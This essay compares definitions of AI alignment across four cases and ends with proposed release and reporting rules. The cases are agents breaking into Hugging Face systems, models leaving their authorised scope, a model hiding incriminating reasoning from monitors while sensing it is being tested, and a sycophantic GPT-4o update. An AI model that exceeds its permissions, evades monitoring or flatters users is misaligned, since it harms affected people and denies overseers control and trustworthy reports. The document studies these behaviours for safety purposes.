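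A researcher who fears a takeover would find both explanations worrying, because people can't control a model that doesn't keep to limits, but would find deliberate violations much more alarming. Social Judiciousness hardly applies yet, since it concerns a system in its actual setting and the public never used this one. Under the Safety Conception, testing for such behaviour to prevent harm is AI safety research. On the acceptable-risk definition, OpenAI seems to have judged the model too risky to release. Withholding the model doesn't make it safe inside the company, though, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran mostly on an unreleased model.

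Most of these verdicts could change depending on how often the model strayed and what it did. A model that reads one extra file in every million tasks might be acceptable, but one that switches off its own monitoring that often probably isn't. It would also matter whether the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have stopped the model.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched earlier in September, can look better or worse aligned depending on the measure. OpenAI calls it "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and reports that it is better at staying within its authorised scope. Transformer points to other findings in the system card, the report on the model's tests that OpenAI published with it. Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, and it can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also remarkably aware of being tested, which might partly explain its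 good behaviour. Astra is therefore better aligned than Sol if the standard is staying in scope, but it may be worse by LaCroix's standard, which includes how well people can observe and verify what a system does.

### The GPT-4o update that pleased its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy,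 and it released the update.

Whether the update was aligned on Task Reliability depends on whose wishes count. People who tried it gave it good ratings, so by that measure it did what users wanted, but OpenAI's developers hadn't wanted a model that flattered people. It would also fail Jha and colleagues' stricter standard of maximal competence, since bad advice falls short even if it delights the person who receives it.

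Under intent alignment, the verdict on GPT-4o is unclear. If a woman asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her job to sell her paintings, she wants good advice, and she probably also wants to hear that her plan is brilliant. A model trying to help her and a model trying to please her would often give the same reply, and would differ only when the plan was bad. The new reward might suggest that GPT-4o was trying to please people, but it doesn't settle the question, because Christiano warned against assuming that a system tries to get whatever its training rewarded.

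The update was clearly misaligned by the standard of Social Judiciousness. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so flattery that would do little damage coming from one friend could easily become a social trend. Takeover Avoidance hardly applies, since GPT-4o showed no sign of seeking control, though somebody might worry about a later model that learned to manage people by flattering them.

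Work against sycophancy is AI safety research under the Safety Conception if flattery harms people. The acceptable-risk definition requires more information. Safety engineers traditionally count psychological damage as a harm only if it is severe, so they would want to know how often the update left somebody seriously worse off. They might accept the same flattery in a program that writes birthday messages but reject it in one that people use during a mental health crisis.

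If most users who rated the answers highly still endorsed the advice a month later, the update would look better on intent alignment and Task Reliability. If OpenAI had intended to build a model that flattered users, the update would also have been aligned with its developers, but its effects on society would have been just as bad.

### The verdicts side by side

| Conception | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-4o update |
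|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Misaligned | Aligned but mistaken at first; Opus 4.7 later misaligned in at least two runs; Mythos 5 unclear | Depends on why it left its scope | Unclear |
| Task Reliability | Misaligned | Followed the prompt but not its purpose | Misaligned to some degree | Aligned by users' ratings, misaligned by developers' aims |
| Social Judiciousness | No clear verdict | No clear verdict | Hardly applies before release | Misaligned |
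| Takeover Avoidance | Misaligned | Mostly not misaligned; Opus 4.7 doubtful | Warning sign | Not misaligned |
| Safety Conception (would preventing it be safety research?) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if flattery harms people |
| Acceptable-risk definition | Unsafe | Unsafe | Apparently too risky to release | Depends on the use and on which harms count |

Some of the uncertainty in the table comes from missing facts. If OpenAI published the transcripts of its tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, people could probably agree on why the model left its scope. But the verdicts on the GPT-4o update conflict even though everyone already accepts that people liked it and that it encouraged some of them to act badly.

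The Safety Conception is so broad that it leads to nearly the same verdict in every case, so it doesn't help someone choose between two models.

### If there is one definition

Anyone who thinks "aligned" has a single definition must call some of these verdicts mistaken. If the right definition is intent alignment, people who called the GPT-4o update misaligned because of its social effects were using the wrong word, unless they could show that the model wasn't trying to do what its users wanted. By the same definition, if Mythos 5 sincerely believed in the simulation, it was aligned while its code was running on 15 real systems.

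A system could be aligned and still be unsafe, just as a conscientious surgeon could operate on the wrong patient because somebody switched the labels. Her good character wouldn't show that the hospital was safe. A single definition also makes it easier to hold companies to their claims. If "alignment" has one meaning, critics can show that a company has misused the word without first finding out which sense it had in mind.

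Her opponents can ask what the other people got wrong. Someone who thinks a whale is a fish has a false belief about whales. But an engineer at the firm whose computers ran Mythos 5's code might know everything Anthropic knows about the incident and still call the model misaligned. He wants to know whether he can trust it near his computers, and he has good reason to say he can't. She can recommend that he use a different word, but she hasn't found any mistake in his judgement of the model.

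A company also can't decide from her definition whether to release anything, since it covers only the model's motives. She will have to consider reliability, social effects and risk under other names, and then decide how much each matters.

She could instead choose a wider definition, under which a system is aligned only if it meets every standard in the table that applies to it. None of the systems in the four cases would then count as aligned. But the research model that stopped its attack would get the same verdict as Opus 4.7, which carried on, and Anthropic most needs to know about that difference when it trains the next model.

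### If there are several

Someone who thinks there are several definitions has to say in what respect a system is aligned, and with whom. They could say that the GPT-4o update was aligned with its users' immediate ratings but not with OpenAI's aims, or with the interests of people who needed honest advice. These verdicts can all be true at once, so nobody has to withdraw one. But OpenAI still had to decide, for each group of users, whether to release the whole update.

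One way to reach a decision is to set a minimum for each respect that matters. Let *sᵢ* be the system's score in respect *i*, and let *tᵢ* be the lowest score that people will accept. The rule is then:

Release the system only if *sᵢ* ≥ *tᵢ* for every *i* on the list.

Under this rule, unlike a weighted sum, a high score in one respect can't make up for a failure in another. If GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the minimum for staying within scope, it would fail however well it programmed. The rule works only if the people who write the list of minimums think of the right things. A minimum for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI hadn't put sycophancy on its list.

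A rule about releases would not have prevented either set of break-ins, because they happened during tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies therefore need to make some of these decisions before they train a model further or give it tools. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training and to test the alignment of models it uses only internally. When its monitors raise the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

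The pluralist's greatest difficulty is that somebody has to choose the minimums. Hugging Face would presumably want a much stricter limit on straying out of scope than a company that sells persistent agents. Developers might never be able to release a model if everyone affected by it had a veto, but if they chose all the minimums themselves, other people would bear risks they had never accepted. Großmann argues that the people who deploy AI agents, or give them resources, should remain identifiable and accountable for the consequences. That would give developers a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be.

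His opponent can add that he has brought back a single verdict under another name, since "fit for release" is also a yes-or-no judgement about the whole system. He can accept this, because he denies only that "aligned" has one meaning and can still think a company has to make one decision.

### Choosing the flattering definition

Several definitions also give a developer several chances to make its model look good. Suppose that a new model is no better than the old one overall, and that on each of six independent measures it is equally likely to come out ahead or behind. The chance that it comes out ahead on at least one of them is:

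1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64, or about 98 per cent.

If a developer can choose a measure after seeing the results, it can almost always announce that its new model is "better aligned". Real measures overlap, so its chance of finding a favorable one would usually be lower than if they were independent, but still high enough that the announcement would be almost no evidence of better alignment.

Companies can choose a definition that favours their own models. According to Transformer, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at its launch, although the model's own system card contained the worrying results about monitoring. Anthropic judged its three incidents mainly by what the models believed, which is the standard on which they did best. Its conclusion may still be right, and it admitted that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wanted. But an outside reader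 can't easily tell whether a company chose a definition because it was the right one or because it was the most favourable.

A single definition doesn't remove this problem if companies choose the definition. OpenAI could have defined "aligned" as giving users answers they rate highly. It could then have called the GPT-4o update aligned, and people who complained about the update's effects would have had to dispute the definition first.

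The pluralist can offer a stricter rule. A developer may call a new model "better aligned", without qualification, only if it is at least as good as the old one on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the developer must say where the model improved and where it got worse. Under this rule, OpenAI could have said that Astra stays within its scope better than Sol, but would also have had to say that Astra is harder to monitor. The developer would have to publish the list of measures before it had any results, and preferably someone else would write the list.

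Transformer could criticise OpenAI's claim because OpenAI had published the unfavourable results itself. Reporting several measures therefore gives critics evidence they can use. But most customers will see the slogan and never open the system card, so the rule would protect them only if an auditor or a regulator could make the developer qualify its claim.
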